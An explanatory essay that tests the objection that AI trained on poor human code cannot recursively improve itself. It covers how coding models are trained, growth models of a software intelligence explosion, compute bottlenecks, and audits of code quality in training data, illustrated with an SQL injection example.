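# Could AI that writes AI lead to a singularity if it learned from bad human code?

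## The question and what a reader needs to know first

Recursive self-improvement is the idea that an AI system could design and build a better AI system, which could then build an even better one, and so on. Some writers expect this process to accelerate until AI far exceeds human ability, an outcome they call a singularity. The idea goes back to the 1960s, but for most of the time since, nobody knew how to build such machines. Large language models now write much of the code at some of the companies that develop them, including code for training later models.

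Language models learned to program largely from code that people had published, much of it on GitHub, the website where developers store and share their projects. The quality of that code is uneven, so a programmer might doubt that AI trained on it could improve itself without limit. A model that has absorbed other people's bugs and shortcuts would presumably write them into the next model, which would learn from them in turn.

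Whether the doubt holds depends a good deal on how a model learns from code in the first place.

### How developers make a coding model

A coding model is a large language model trained to write and change computer programs. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn any text into a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers train the model by adjusting the weights in stages, and human code plays a different part in each stage.

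In pretraining, the model works through a huge collection of text and code and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Training pushes down the average surprise,

L = −(1/N) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where N is the number of tokens and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The formula has no term for whether a program runs. If most programmers handle some situation incorrectly, a model lowers L by expecting the incorrect version there.

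The collections often reach trillions of tokens, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) lists GitHub and the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow among the sources of code. Developers select from what is available. For the model in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), they used GitHub projects with more than ten stars, which users give to projects they like, and the bug reports and proposed changes attached to those projects. From these they made 90 billion tokens of exercises in which the model reads a description of a problem, finds the right file and writes the repair. The model therefore learns from how people fix code as well as from the code itself.

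A model that only imitates its training data can produce odd results. *No Second Run* (2026) describes 801-30B, a model that the groups SII and Xinxu AI trained from scratch on 11.8 trillion tokens. When someone gave an early pilot version only the word "deepseek", it produced what looked like a secret access key and then repeated one block of settings until it hit the length limit. The cause was a batch of badly cleaned configuration files in the code portion of the training data.

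The next stage, fine-tuning, trains the model on the same kind of prediction but with far fewer examples. Developers choose examples that show the behavior they want, such as a request with a good answer or a bug with its repair. People write some of these examples and other models write the rest. A light round of fine-tuning for 801-30B used about 6 billion tokens, roughly 1/2,000 of the number used in pretraining.

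Reinforcement learning trains a model without giving it an answer to copy. The model makes several attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Suppose the model tries four times to fix a bug and only one attempt passes the tests. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the average is 0.25. Training makes the successful attempt more likely because it scored 0.75 above the average, and the other three less likely because they scored 0.25 below it. A verifier is anything that can score code without an example solution to compare it with, such as a test, a compiler, a timer or a proof checker.

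Human code still provides the setting for the exercise at this stage. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (KwaiKAT team, 2026) describes rebuilding real software projects so that each runs in isolation with two sets of tests. One set fails before the repair and must pass afterwards. The other already passes and must keep passing, which catches a repair that breaks something else. The project and its fault come from people, but the model has to find its own repair. *Let Execution Do the Teaching* (Mishra, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach on a small scale, with practice built from compiler errors and failing tests. On 26 C++ tasks, the best model succeeded 45.2% of the time in the first round of tests and 61.5% within two rounds, having seen the test results before the second.

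Commercial developers combine all these stages. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trained its own model. Cursor started with Kimi K2.5, a general model that another developer had pretrained. It continued the pretraining on mostly code, fine-tuned the model briefly, and then ran large-scale reinforcement learning in copies of real working sessions. The scores in that last stage reflected whether the code was correct and concise and followed good engineering practice.

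Even a freshly pretrained model may have learned partly from other models. The 801-30B developers, for example, used coding agents, which are coding models that can also run programs, read the results and keep working on a task. They had these agents work through 220,000 pull requests (changes that people had proposed to real projects) and put more than 100 billion tokens of the agents' checked work into the later part of pretraining.

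### What people mean by AI improving itself

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and criticizes the field for using the same terms for very different ambitions. The same happens in public discussion, where one term can refer to both an engineer's coding assistant and a runaway superintelligence.

The most ordinary case is AI that helps engineers write code. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code being merged into the company's codebase as of May. People still chose the goals and decided which results to trust. Pickering (2026) argues in *The Myth of Recursive AI Self-Improvement* that this is only AI-assisted development, since people continue to set the objectives and check the data. In the 801-30B project, agents searched 1,053 subsets of training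 data for the source of faults, while people decided which faults to pursue first and whether to approve each fix. The team still calls this recursive self-improvement, under a definition in which the whole project improves, including its researchers.

Chen and colleagues point out that an agent can also change its own harness, meaning the instructions, tool definitions, stored notes and control code that turn a bare model into an agent. An agent that writes itself a better search tool may do better work with the same weights. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) treats changes to the harness as a fast loop and changes to the model as a slower one.

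Recursive self-improvement in the strict sense means AI systems designing and building their own successors, each better at doing so than the last. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the condition that each system be better at building its successor to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who distinguished getting better at tasks from getting better at improving. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that the process may involve many agents, both people and machines, rather than a single program rewriting itself, as long as the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. A rising share of labor done by AI does not by itself show that recursive self-improvement is happening.

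A small experiment shows that AI can build AI without building a successor. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, asked an AI system, as an ordinary user, to train as large a language model from scratch as it could. It did the whole job after one short prompt and made some improvements when he asked for them, but the new model was still far weaker than the system that had built it. It is also not settled how much human work the term "recursive self-improvement" allows. Conitzer recalls that members of a working group in October 2026 found they had different setups in mind. In some, people still carried out some of the steps, while in others they only supplied hardware and approved proposals. Anthropic wrote in June that full recursive self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable.

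A singularity here means improvement that keeps accelerating until AI far exceeds human ability. In the mathematical model of the process, it means growth without bound in finite time. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge took up the argument and, as *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) recounts, predicted that successors would arrive on ever shorter timescales. Recursive self-improvement could happen without a singularity. If each successor were better than the last by a smaller and smaller margin, progress might level off.

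The programmer's doubt applies most directly to AI building its successors. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement most narrowly as AI systems producing better code and designs for the next generation of AI. If the code cannot get better, this kind of self-improvement is immediately in doubt.

### The objection, premise by premise

Put in full, the objection has five premises.

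1. Coding models learn to program from human code.
2. Much of that code is poor.
3. A model cannot write better code than it learned from.
4. Once models' own code enters the training data, faults accumulate.
5. An AI that writes no better code cannot build a better AI.

The conclusion is that the loop stalls or runs down.

Those two endings rest on different premises. Premise 3, the ceiling claim, combines with the first two premises to hold a model's code at or below a mediocre human standard. Premise 5 turns that limit on code into a limit on AI, so the loop stalls. Premise 4, the decay claim, adds that the code gets worse with each generation, because each model learns partly from the faulty code of the one before, and so the loop runs down. Both endings need premise 5, because without it a model could go on writing mediocre code and still help to produce a better model.

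Two of the premises are ambiguous. "Poor" in premise 2 may mean that code gives wrong results, is open to attack, runs slowly, relies on outdated methods, or is hard for others to understand and change. A program can be bad in one of these ways and fine in the others. Premise 3 could set the ceiling at the quality of the typical code in the collection or of the best code in it. If the best code sets the ceiling, premise 2 matters little, because a small amount of excellent code would raise the ceiling however much bad code surrounded it.

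Two essays from 2026 come close to the whole argument, though each leaves parts of it out. In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September, the software consultant Matt Heusser (2026) uses the comparison of a photocopier. Repeated copying gradually loses the quality of the original, whereas recursive self-improvement would require a machine whose copies kept getting better. Heusser first accuses AI companies of having changed the meaning of the term. He argues that they now use it for an AI that gathers the data and runs the training of a new model, while the public understands it to mean something very different. He adds that the process is not even recursive in the programming sense, because no function calls itself and returns a result, and each version just replaces the one before. He allows that a model might produce a slightly better and more expensive model, with the gains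 shrinking toward some hard limit.

Heusser argues that AI would decay without people to check its work. People have trained these systems by marking what was wrong with their output, and without those people, something else has to decide whether an answer is correct. The AI could use other tools or generate its own checks, but he thinks that would only bring back the photocopy problem. He identifies this problem with model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy that researchers have seen when successive models train mostly on their predecessors' output. If the training data contains machine-written material below the human standard and nobody filters it out, he argues, bad data will produce bad output. This argument relies mainly on premise 4 and very little on premise 2, because photocopying degrades even a perfect original.

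The other essay, *AI Is a Mirror of Our Engineering Culture*, starts from the quality of the human code that models learn from. Its author, who runs hiring at the software firm NineTwoThree, puts the number of projects on GitHub at more than 518 million and describes most of them as personal, inactive or abandoned, such as student exercises, prototypes and code written the night before a deadline. Excellent public projects like the operating system Linux are a tiny fraction, and companies keep much of their best code private. The author argues that a model reproduces the most probable pattern in its training data, which in a collection like this is mediocre. Later training on human preferences shifts the output but doesn't remove this tendency. Meanwhile, machine-written code enters the public projects that future models will learn from.

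That covers premises 1, 2 and 4. The essay supports premise 3 less strongly than the objection needs, because what a model usually writes doesn't settle what it could write if pushed to do better. The author partly concedes this, noting that a team that automatically rejects bad code gets cleaner code from the same model, and that collapse may play out differently in code than in ordinary text because code has compilers and tests. The essay is about software companies and does not discuss a singularity or premise 5.

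A related objection concerns a lack of variety rather than bad code. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) compares a closed loop of AI systems to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the sound becomes noise. He accepts that a machine can check code, and that training on checkable answers has made models better at it. But he worries that many copies of one model, with the same training, will tend to converge on the same tasks and ideas. Passing more tests does not help them choose what to work on next.

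## The argument that AI building better AI could accelerate without limit

In 1965, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so he reasoned that such a machine could design even better machines, and those could design better ones in turn. He concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

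Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because a machine could be better than people at designing machines and still be unable to design one better than itself. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) object to Good's sentence on other grounds, pointing out that an explosion need not follow if new ideas become harder to find or the process runs short of something it needs.

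The quality of human code plays no part in Good's reasoning. Someone who raises the objection about bad code could accept all of his reasoning and still doubt that people could build the first ultraintelligent machine from mediocre code.

The modern version of the argument starts from a weaker assumption. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson suppose only that AI systems can do all the research and development that people at a leading AI company could do from a desk. They then ask what would happen if the stock of computer chips stopped growing. If progress kept speeding up anyway, they would call it a software intelligence explosion. "Software" here covers everything except the chips, including the model's design, training methods, training data and harness.

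Automation would first greatly increase the number of researchers. The chips used to train a leading model can then run many copies of it, probably hundreds of thousands in 2025 by Eth and Davidson's estimate, and many millions within a few years. The first copies might think slowly and use a lot of computing power. If a copy needed thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Better software would soon make the copies faster and reduce the computing power they need. Eth and Davidson estimated that software efficiency was doubling about every six months and guessed that automation might shorten the doubling time to a month or two.

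That is a one-time jump. To show what determines whether progress speeds up further, they imagine a single AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen, the two AIs need three months and the four AIs that follow need four and a half. Progress slows even though the number of AI researchers keeps doubling. If each doubling instead takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the second takes three papers, which the two AIs finish in a month and a half. Each later doubling is faster still, and infinitely many fit into eight months. The break-even point is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last.

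### The growth model

Economists describe the same contest with an equation for the growth rate of software:

growth rate of S = k · R^λ · S^(−β).

S measures how much AI work the software can get out of a fixed set of chips, R is the research effort, and k is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps. If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the rate of progress, but researchers duplicate each other's work, so λ is usually lower. The exponent β describes how much harder improvements are to find as the software gets better.

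When people do the research, R depends on how many of them the companies hire. When AI does it, R grows in proportion to S, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Replacing R with S, and letting k absorb the constant of proportion, gives

growth rate of S = k · S^(λ−β).

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls.

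Forecasters usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research. If research effort and software efficiency have both been growing at steady rates, the gain from extra effort must exactly offset the growing difficulty, which means software efficiency doubles r times for each doubling of total research effort. This lets forecasters estimate r from past growth, before AI takes over the work. Once AI does, progress accelerates if r is above 1.

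Under the equation, the time S takes to double is proportional to S^(β−λ), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, then r = 1.2, and each doubling takes 2^(−0.1), or about 0.933, times as long as the last. These times form a geometric series that sums to 1/(1 − 0.933), or about 15 times the length of the first doubling. If the first doubling takes a month, infinitely many doublings fit into about 15 months, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense.

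With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last. Software still improves without limit, but only over an infinite amount of time. The table compares the two cases, assuming the first doubling takes one month.

| Improvement in software | Months needed if r = 1.2 | Months needed if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 | 1 |
| 32 times | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| About 1,000 times | 7.5 | 14 |
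| About 1 million times | 11 | 42 |
| About 1 billion times | 13 | 98 |
| Without limit | 15 | Never |

The two cases look much alike in the first few months. A 32-fold improvement takes four to six months in both, so an observer could not easily tell them apart. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar point using a reproduction number, which measures whether the effect of each improvement grows or shrinks over successive development cycles. AI could cross the threshold from shrinking to growing effects before anybody noticed an acceleration, and progress could also be very fast without crossing it.

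### Estimates of the returns to research

Most of the evidence on r comes from comparing how fast software improved in a field with how fast research effort grew there. Eth and Davidson rely heavily on the research group Epoch AI, which used the number of researchers as a stand-in for effort. Epoch's central estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best allocation of resources), 1.6 for data efficiency in reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson also make a very rough estimate of 4 for algorithms in general, based on efficiency gains of 28% a year and a programming workforce that grew about 7% a year.

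They adjust these numbers in both directions. The measurements miss gains from fine-tuning and better harnesses, and they mostly capture doing the same task more efficiently, not new abilities. Including these gains raises their best guess to between 1 and 4. But the number of chips was growing throughout the period, and some of the progress may have depended on that, so they lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed number of chips. This range includes both of the worked cases above, so their conclusion that an explosion is "at least decently likely" depends a good deal on judgment.

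In a follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden turn such guesses into a forecast. They let r start anywhere between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, the value in the accelerating example. They assume that automation would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times faster. In about 60% of their simulations, at least three years' worth of AI progress at recent rates happened within a single year, and in about 20%, at least ten years' worth did. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers.

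Software has been improving quickly by every available measure. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability, so efficiency doubles every four to five months. Better training data appears to account for much of this, based on small-scale pretraining experiments in Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026). But a fast rate alone doesn't determine r, which would be only 1 if research effort was growing just as fast.

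### Where poor code would enter the model

The effect of poor code on this argument depends on which part of the equation it changes. In the simplest case, bugs waste half of all research, at every stage and for every generation of AI. This halves k, so each doubling takes twice as long. In the example with r = 1.2, the first doubling takes two months instead of one, and the infinite series of doublings takes 30 months instead of 15. Progress is slower but still accelerates, because λ and β are unchanged.

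The estimates probably include some of this drag already, since they are based on years when people wrote the software, with ordinary human bugs and shortcuts. Software efficiency kept doubling despite those faults. If automated researchers wrote code about as good as that, there would be no reason to subtract anything further. They might do worse, since research code at a leading laboratory could be better than the average project on GitHub, but a fixed gap in quality would still only lower k.

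A drag that gets worse as the software improves is more serious. For example, each generation of AI might build on a larger pile of faulty code and spend more of its time on repairs. If this multiplies the pace of progress by an additional factor of S^(−δ), the growth rate becomes k · S^(λ−β−δ), which has the same effect as raising β by δ. Faults could also lower λ if more AI researchers working at once made more conflicting changes that others had to sort out.

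In the example with r = 1.2, λ exceeds β by only 0.1, so acceleration stops if each doubling of software efficiency brings a further loss of about 7% in research productivity. With r = 3 and λ = 1, the loss would have to be about 37% per doubling. The decay claim, that faults accumulate when models learn from earlier models' code, therefore defeats the argument only if the faults accumulate fast enough. If better models instead find a larger share of bugs, the drag shrinks as S rises, and progress accelerates more than in the historical estimates.

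The remaining possibility is a ceiling. A simple way to include one is to multiply the growth rate by a factor that falls to zero at some maximum level of software, S_max:

growth rate of S = k · S^(λ−β) · (1 − S/S_max).

Progress now stops at S_max whatever the other numbers are, and it stops accelerating well before that. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the growth rate peaks when software reaches one eleventh of the maximum. If S_max is 1,000 times the starting level, growth speeds up until software is about 90 times better than at the start, then slows. If S_max is only 10 times the starting level, growth slows from the beginning.

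So the objection works only if there is a ceiling on S or a drag that worsens quickly. The ceiling claim puts a limit on the quality of a model's code, which S does not measure. It implies a limit on S only when combined with the objection's fifth premise, that an AI that writes no better code cannot build a better AI.

Nobody disputes that some ceiling exists. Davidson and Houlden model this ceiling by making r fall slightly with each doubling until it reaches zero. They place the ceiling at between a million and ten quadrillion times the efficiency of the first fully automated systems. They start from the idea that training could become about 10,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning, and they admit that much of the rest is guesswork. Poor code would stall the process early only if it imposed a far lower ceiling.

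A limit on one part of the work can also slow overall progress. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. If kernels already run at 50% of the maximum possible efficiency, better programming can at most double their speed. Similarly, if training has two steps that cost the same, and AI makes one a thousand times cheaper but cannot improve the other, the total cost falls only by about half. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making a model run faster, and less with the basic design of models. They therefore think that progress may come in growth spurts that end when the part AI has improved less becomes the bottleneck. An AI that wrote excellent code where speed could be measured and mediocre code elsewhere would fit this pattern.

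### Limits that would remain even with perfect code

AI research requires experiments as well as ideas, and experiments use chips. The model above doesn't account for this. Suppose a company had ten times as many researchers but no more chips. The researchers might make up for the shortage of chips by choosing and designing experiments more carefully. Economists would then call researchers and computing power substitutes. Or every good idea might need a large experiment to show whether it works. The two would then be complements, and most of the new researchers would end up waiting to use the chips.

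Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show how acceleration depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily a company replaces one input with the other when their relative price changes. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes and acceleration still requires λ to exceed β. If σ is exactly 1, only the researchers' share of λ counts. In the example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, computing power would stop the acceleration if its share were more than a sixth. If σ is below 1, the chips cap research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Acceleration would then require β to be negative, meaning that improvements get easier to find as software gets better. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without any AI help.

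Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Chips became much cheaper relative to salaries between 2014 and 2024, so the amount of computing power the companies used per employee should show how easily they could switch between the two. This gave a σ of 2.58, which means that computing power and researchers are strong substitutes. But leading models also grew enormously during this time, so an experiment near the size of a leading model became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu counted these large experiments as the input instead of raw computing power, σ was −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

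The same data thus support opposite conclusions, depending on whether researchers need experiments at full scale. There are also only 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. They don't claim to know which conclusion is right.

Davidson had defended the possibility of an explosion a few months earlier, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He was responding to critics at Epoch AI who had cited an estimate of σ = 0.7 for labor and capital in American manufacturing. By Davidson's calculation, with a value like that, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could make AI software progress only about six times faster than today. Estimates from across the economy give maximum speeds between about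 2 and 100 times the current one. Davidson finds a maximum below 10 times implausible. He argues that very capable researchers could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early and improve every part of the system, while a washing machine factory offers few comparable opportunities.

He also argues that the real input is the number of experiments. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A critic might object that only experiments near the size of the leading models count. Davidson replies that the world's capacity for these has shrunk over the past decade, since training runs grew faster than the total supply of chips, yet algorithms kept improving. This is a good reply to that objection, but it is less helpful on what would happen with a fixed stock of chips, because researchers had more computing power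 every year of that decade. Davidson himself expects that limited computing power could well hold back the later stages of an explosion. He gives a 10 to 40% chance that software alone would multiply effective training compute by 100,000 within a year.

Some algorithms also help only in very large training runs. If companies found many of their past improvements by moving to larger runs, the historical record would overstate how much they could find with a fixed number of chips. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) agrees that this counts against an explosion. He thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and training runs do not change much in size in that time. He is guessing about companies' internal practices and asks them to publish the data that would settle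 the question.

Poor code would make a shortage of computing power worse. An experiment with a hidden bug uses computing time, and researchers may learn nothing from it or draw a false conclusion. Eth and Davidson list removing bugs before experiments run as one way plentiful AI labor could get more out of a fixed stock of chips. Better code would therefore matter for progress even if it never became part of the finished model.

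In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which was less than outsiders had typically estimated. This supports the view that better software can improve AI a great deal. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible if a good algorithm takes little compute to use but a lot to discover. Most compute does seem to go into discovery. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took up about 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. Kaplan's figures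 therefore do not show that software would keep improving at this rate without new chips.

Pretraining a leading model can also occupy large data centers for months, and if every generation took that long, progress could not speed up indefinitely. Eth and Davidson answer that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. A 30-fold gain could cut training time to a third and still leave a tenfold gain for a more powerful model. They conclude that retraining would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it, though they don't rule out that shorter runs would use up too much of the gain.

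The difficulty of dividing research among many workers could also limit acceleration. Growth models normally assume that more research effort always helps by some fixed proportion, however much there already is. Trammell (2026), an economist at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this cannot be right. Trammell's example is a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could double its productivity in the next ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, put them in place and test them, usually several times over. AI research has similar constraints. Many calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones to finish, and a million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid repeating each other's work and use each other's results.

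Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology" to the model, which includes anything that lets more researchers work usefully at the same time, such as software for coordinating a team of agents. Effective research is limited by either the supply of researchers or this technology, whichever is scarcer. If parallelization technology keeps up with the growing number of AI researchers, the usual forecast holds. If it grows more slowly than the number of researchers but faster than the technology they are working on, an explosion still happens, but later. If it grows more slowly than both, automation may lead to faster growth that does not keep accelerating.

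No one has measured which of these applies. AI researchers might be much easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with identical knowledge and share all their records. But Trammell considers their similarity a severe limitation at present, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. This problem resembles Salvaggio's worry about a closed loop of AI systems, and it has little to do with the quality of the code. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same research problem to find the point at which additional agents mostly duplicate work.

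### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

All of these forecasts begin after AI has taken over the research. Cunningham and colleagues, led by an economist at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, study the earlier period, when people still do much of the work. They look for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up with no growth in the number of people or chips. This requires that the product of three numbers be greater than 1: the returns to research, r; how much AI's capabilities rise when its software improves; and how much more research gets done when AI is more capable.

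They set r at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both seem to have been tripling every year. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points on this index. For acceleration to sustain itself, each additional point would then have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Compounded over 4.5 points, that comes to nearly 100%, so the threshold is the level at which doubling software efficiency also doubles research effort. In the basic model, fully automated research would necessarily reach this threshold.

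The current figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, it was unclear whether AI made programmers faster. In 2026, staff at Anthropic estimated that they were four times as productive with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At this rate, doubling software efficiency would increase research effort by a little under half. This is probably too high, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and working faster doesn't give staff more chips for experiments.

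The calculation averages over a period when AI was rapidly becoming more useful, so the latest models may be closer to the threshold than the 9% figure suggests. Cunningham and colleagues say the number has been rising and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes later measurements at Anthropic, which suggest that the company develops AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

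Cunningham and colleagues also consider that acceleration might stay narrow. AI might become extremely good at the tasks that improve algorithms, many of which are easy to check, without improving as much at messier work. This would meet the condition for acceleration but fall short of the singularity Good had in mind. However, holding the number of chips fixed is a cautious assumption, because revenue from more capable AI pays for more chips and data, which improve the AI further.

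In a note on the paper, METR (2026) lists ways an acceleration could run out, including shortages of data, of computing power for training, and of experiments. Two of the paper's authors write that the evidence for any of these is not overwhelming, and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are least certain about the link between a more capable model and faster algorithmic progress, and the objection about bad human code concerns that same link.

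## What low-quality code is, and what models learn from it

The objection's first two premises are that coding models learn from human code and that much of this code is poor. The second premise depends heavily on what "poor" means, as the short Python function below shows. It looks up a user in a database and returns the user's number if the name and password match.

```python
import hashlib

def log_in(db, name, password):
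    digest = hashlib.md5(password.encode()).hexdigest()
    query = ("SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = '" + name +
             "' AND digest = '" + digest + "'")
    return db.execute(query).fetchone()
```

This function is short, easy to read, and appears to work when tested with one right password and one wrong one. But anybody who enters `alice' --` as the name can log in as Alice with any password. The quotation mark after "alice" ends the name early, and the database treats everything after the two hyphens as a comment, so it never checks the password. Programmers call this attack SQL injection. The function also scrambles passwords with MD5, a once-common method from 1991. Someone who steals the database can now test billions of password guesses per second, so careful programmers have moved to much slower methods.

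The function isn't even fully correct. A user called O'Brien cannot log in, because the apostrophe ends the name early and the database reports an error. Neither of the two tests would reveal this.

*Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 114 papers on faults in training data and in the code that models write. Its categories are correctness, security, robustness (coping with unexpected input), efficiency, maintainability (how easy the code is to change), understandability, and compliance with licenses and privacy rules. Another category applies only to a model's answer as a whole, for example when it breaks off before the program is complete. Outdated code has no category of its own. The review mostly counts it as incorrect, since a program that calls a deleted function will not run. But outdated code can also run without errors, as code that uses MD5 does.

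Correct code is insecure often enough that *A.S.E 2.0* (2026), a security test for coding models, scores correctness and security separately. It takes a real project as it stood just before a security fix, removes the vulnerable code, and asks a model to rewrite it, with no mention of security in the prompt. It then runs the project's tests and launches a known attack. The log-in function would be an example of one of the four possible outcomes, "correct but exploitable", in which the code passes every test but the attack still succeeds.

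### How much of the training code is poor

The Stack v2 is a large public collection of code for training models. *Cracks in The Stack* (Jahanshahi and Mockus, 2025) compared its 583 million files with a record of nearly all public code and its history, and found that 17% of the files had a newer version. About 17% of those had changed in an update whose description contained a word like "fix", "bug" or "error". Together, these figures imply that roughly 3% of the collection, or 17 million files, were old versions of code that had apparently since been repaired. The median update dated from June 2020 and the collection appeared in 2024, so many of the repairs could have been included.

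A smaller edition of the collection, with near-duplicates removed and the rest filtered, contains 87 million files. Even so, almost 20,000 of them had a later version that fixed a publicly catalogued security flaw. The updates contained references to 6,947 different flaws.

Searching for keywords flags some files that had no bugs and misses others that did. When Jahanshahi and Mockus checked 20 updates by hand, three were not clearly bug fixes, and an update can also change files that had nothing wrong with them. The search also misses every bug that nobody noticed and every fix that the programmer described in other words. Jahanshahi and Mockus point out that nobody changed 58% of the files after creating them. They suspect that people rarely used this code, because the first version of a heavily used program is seldom free of errors. That is plausible, but they have no direct evidence for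 it.

In *Quality In, Quality Out*, Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known bad patterns, on 4.4 million Python functions from an earlier version of The Stack. It flagged 4.98% of them. More than half of the problems were departures from recommended practice, such as opening a file without stating its text encoding. Security problems, including SQL injection and use of the MD5 hash function, affected 20% of the flagged functions, and correctness problems affected about 6%.

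An earlier audit, which Improta and colleagues discuss, found problems in 39% to 97% of the functions in three smaller collections. The results differ mostly because the audits counted different things. The earlier one used PyLint, a code checker that most often flagged indentation and overly long lines. Improta and colleagues automatically reformatted all their code before checking it, so those warnings could not arise.

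| What counts as poor | Share of the code |
|---|---|
| Any PyLint warning, including long lines | 39–97% of Python functions |
| Nobody changed it after the first version | 58% of files |
| Any of 686 Semgrep patterns | 5% of Python functions |
| A later update mentions a fix | About 3% of files |
| Python cannot read it at all | 0.8% of Python functions |
| A later update names a catalogued security flaw | 0.02% of files in the filtered edition |

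None of these figures measures how often public code gives the wrong answer. Of the 686 Semgrep rules, 582 concern security and only 37 concern correctness. No rule of this kind can check whether a function matches its description, so a function that calculates tax incorrectly could pass without a warning. The premise that much human code is poor is true if style counts, and probably true of unmaintained code, but the share of code that gives wrong answers is unknown.

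### What the collections contain besides poor code

Public code contains many bug fixes as well as bugs. In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) took 16,899 bugs from Java projects, each fixed by changing a single statement, and searched for the buggy and fixed versions in The Stack v2, a collection of public code. They found the fixed version for 27% of the pairs and the buggy version for 19%. In most cases they found neither. The comparison makes the collection look somewhat better than it is, because the sample could not include bugs that nobody had found.

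Training data also includes a lot of writing about code. SmolLM3, one of the models Al-Kaswan and colleagues studied, learned from bug reports and question-and-answer forums as well as programs. About 10% of the training data for DeepSeek-Coder, the model Improta and colleagues used, was English text from project documentation and Stack Exchange forums. General-purpose models also learn from textbooks, and code reviews and security warnings are public too.

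A flawed program can be useful in this kind of material. If a forum post shows the log-in function and the reply explains SQL injection and gives a safe version, a model needs some knowledge of what is wrong with the code to predict the reply. Test code also helps, because it specifies what a program should do in cases the programmer may have forgotten, such as a name with an apostrophe. The first premise is true but incomplete, since models also learn from people's criticism of code.

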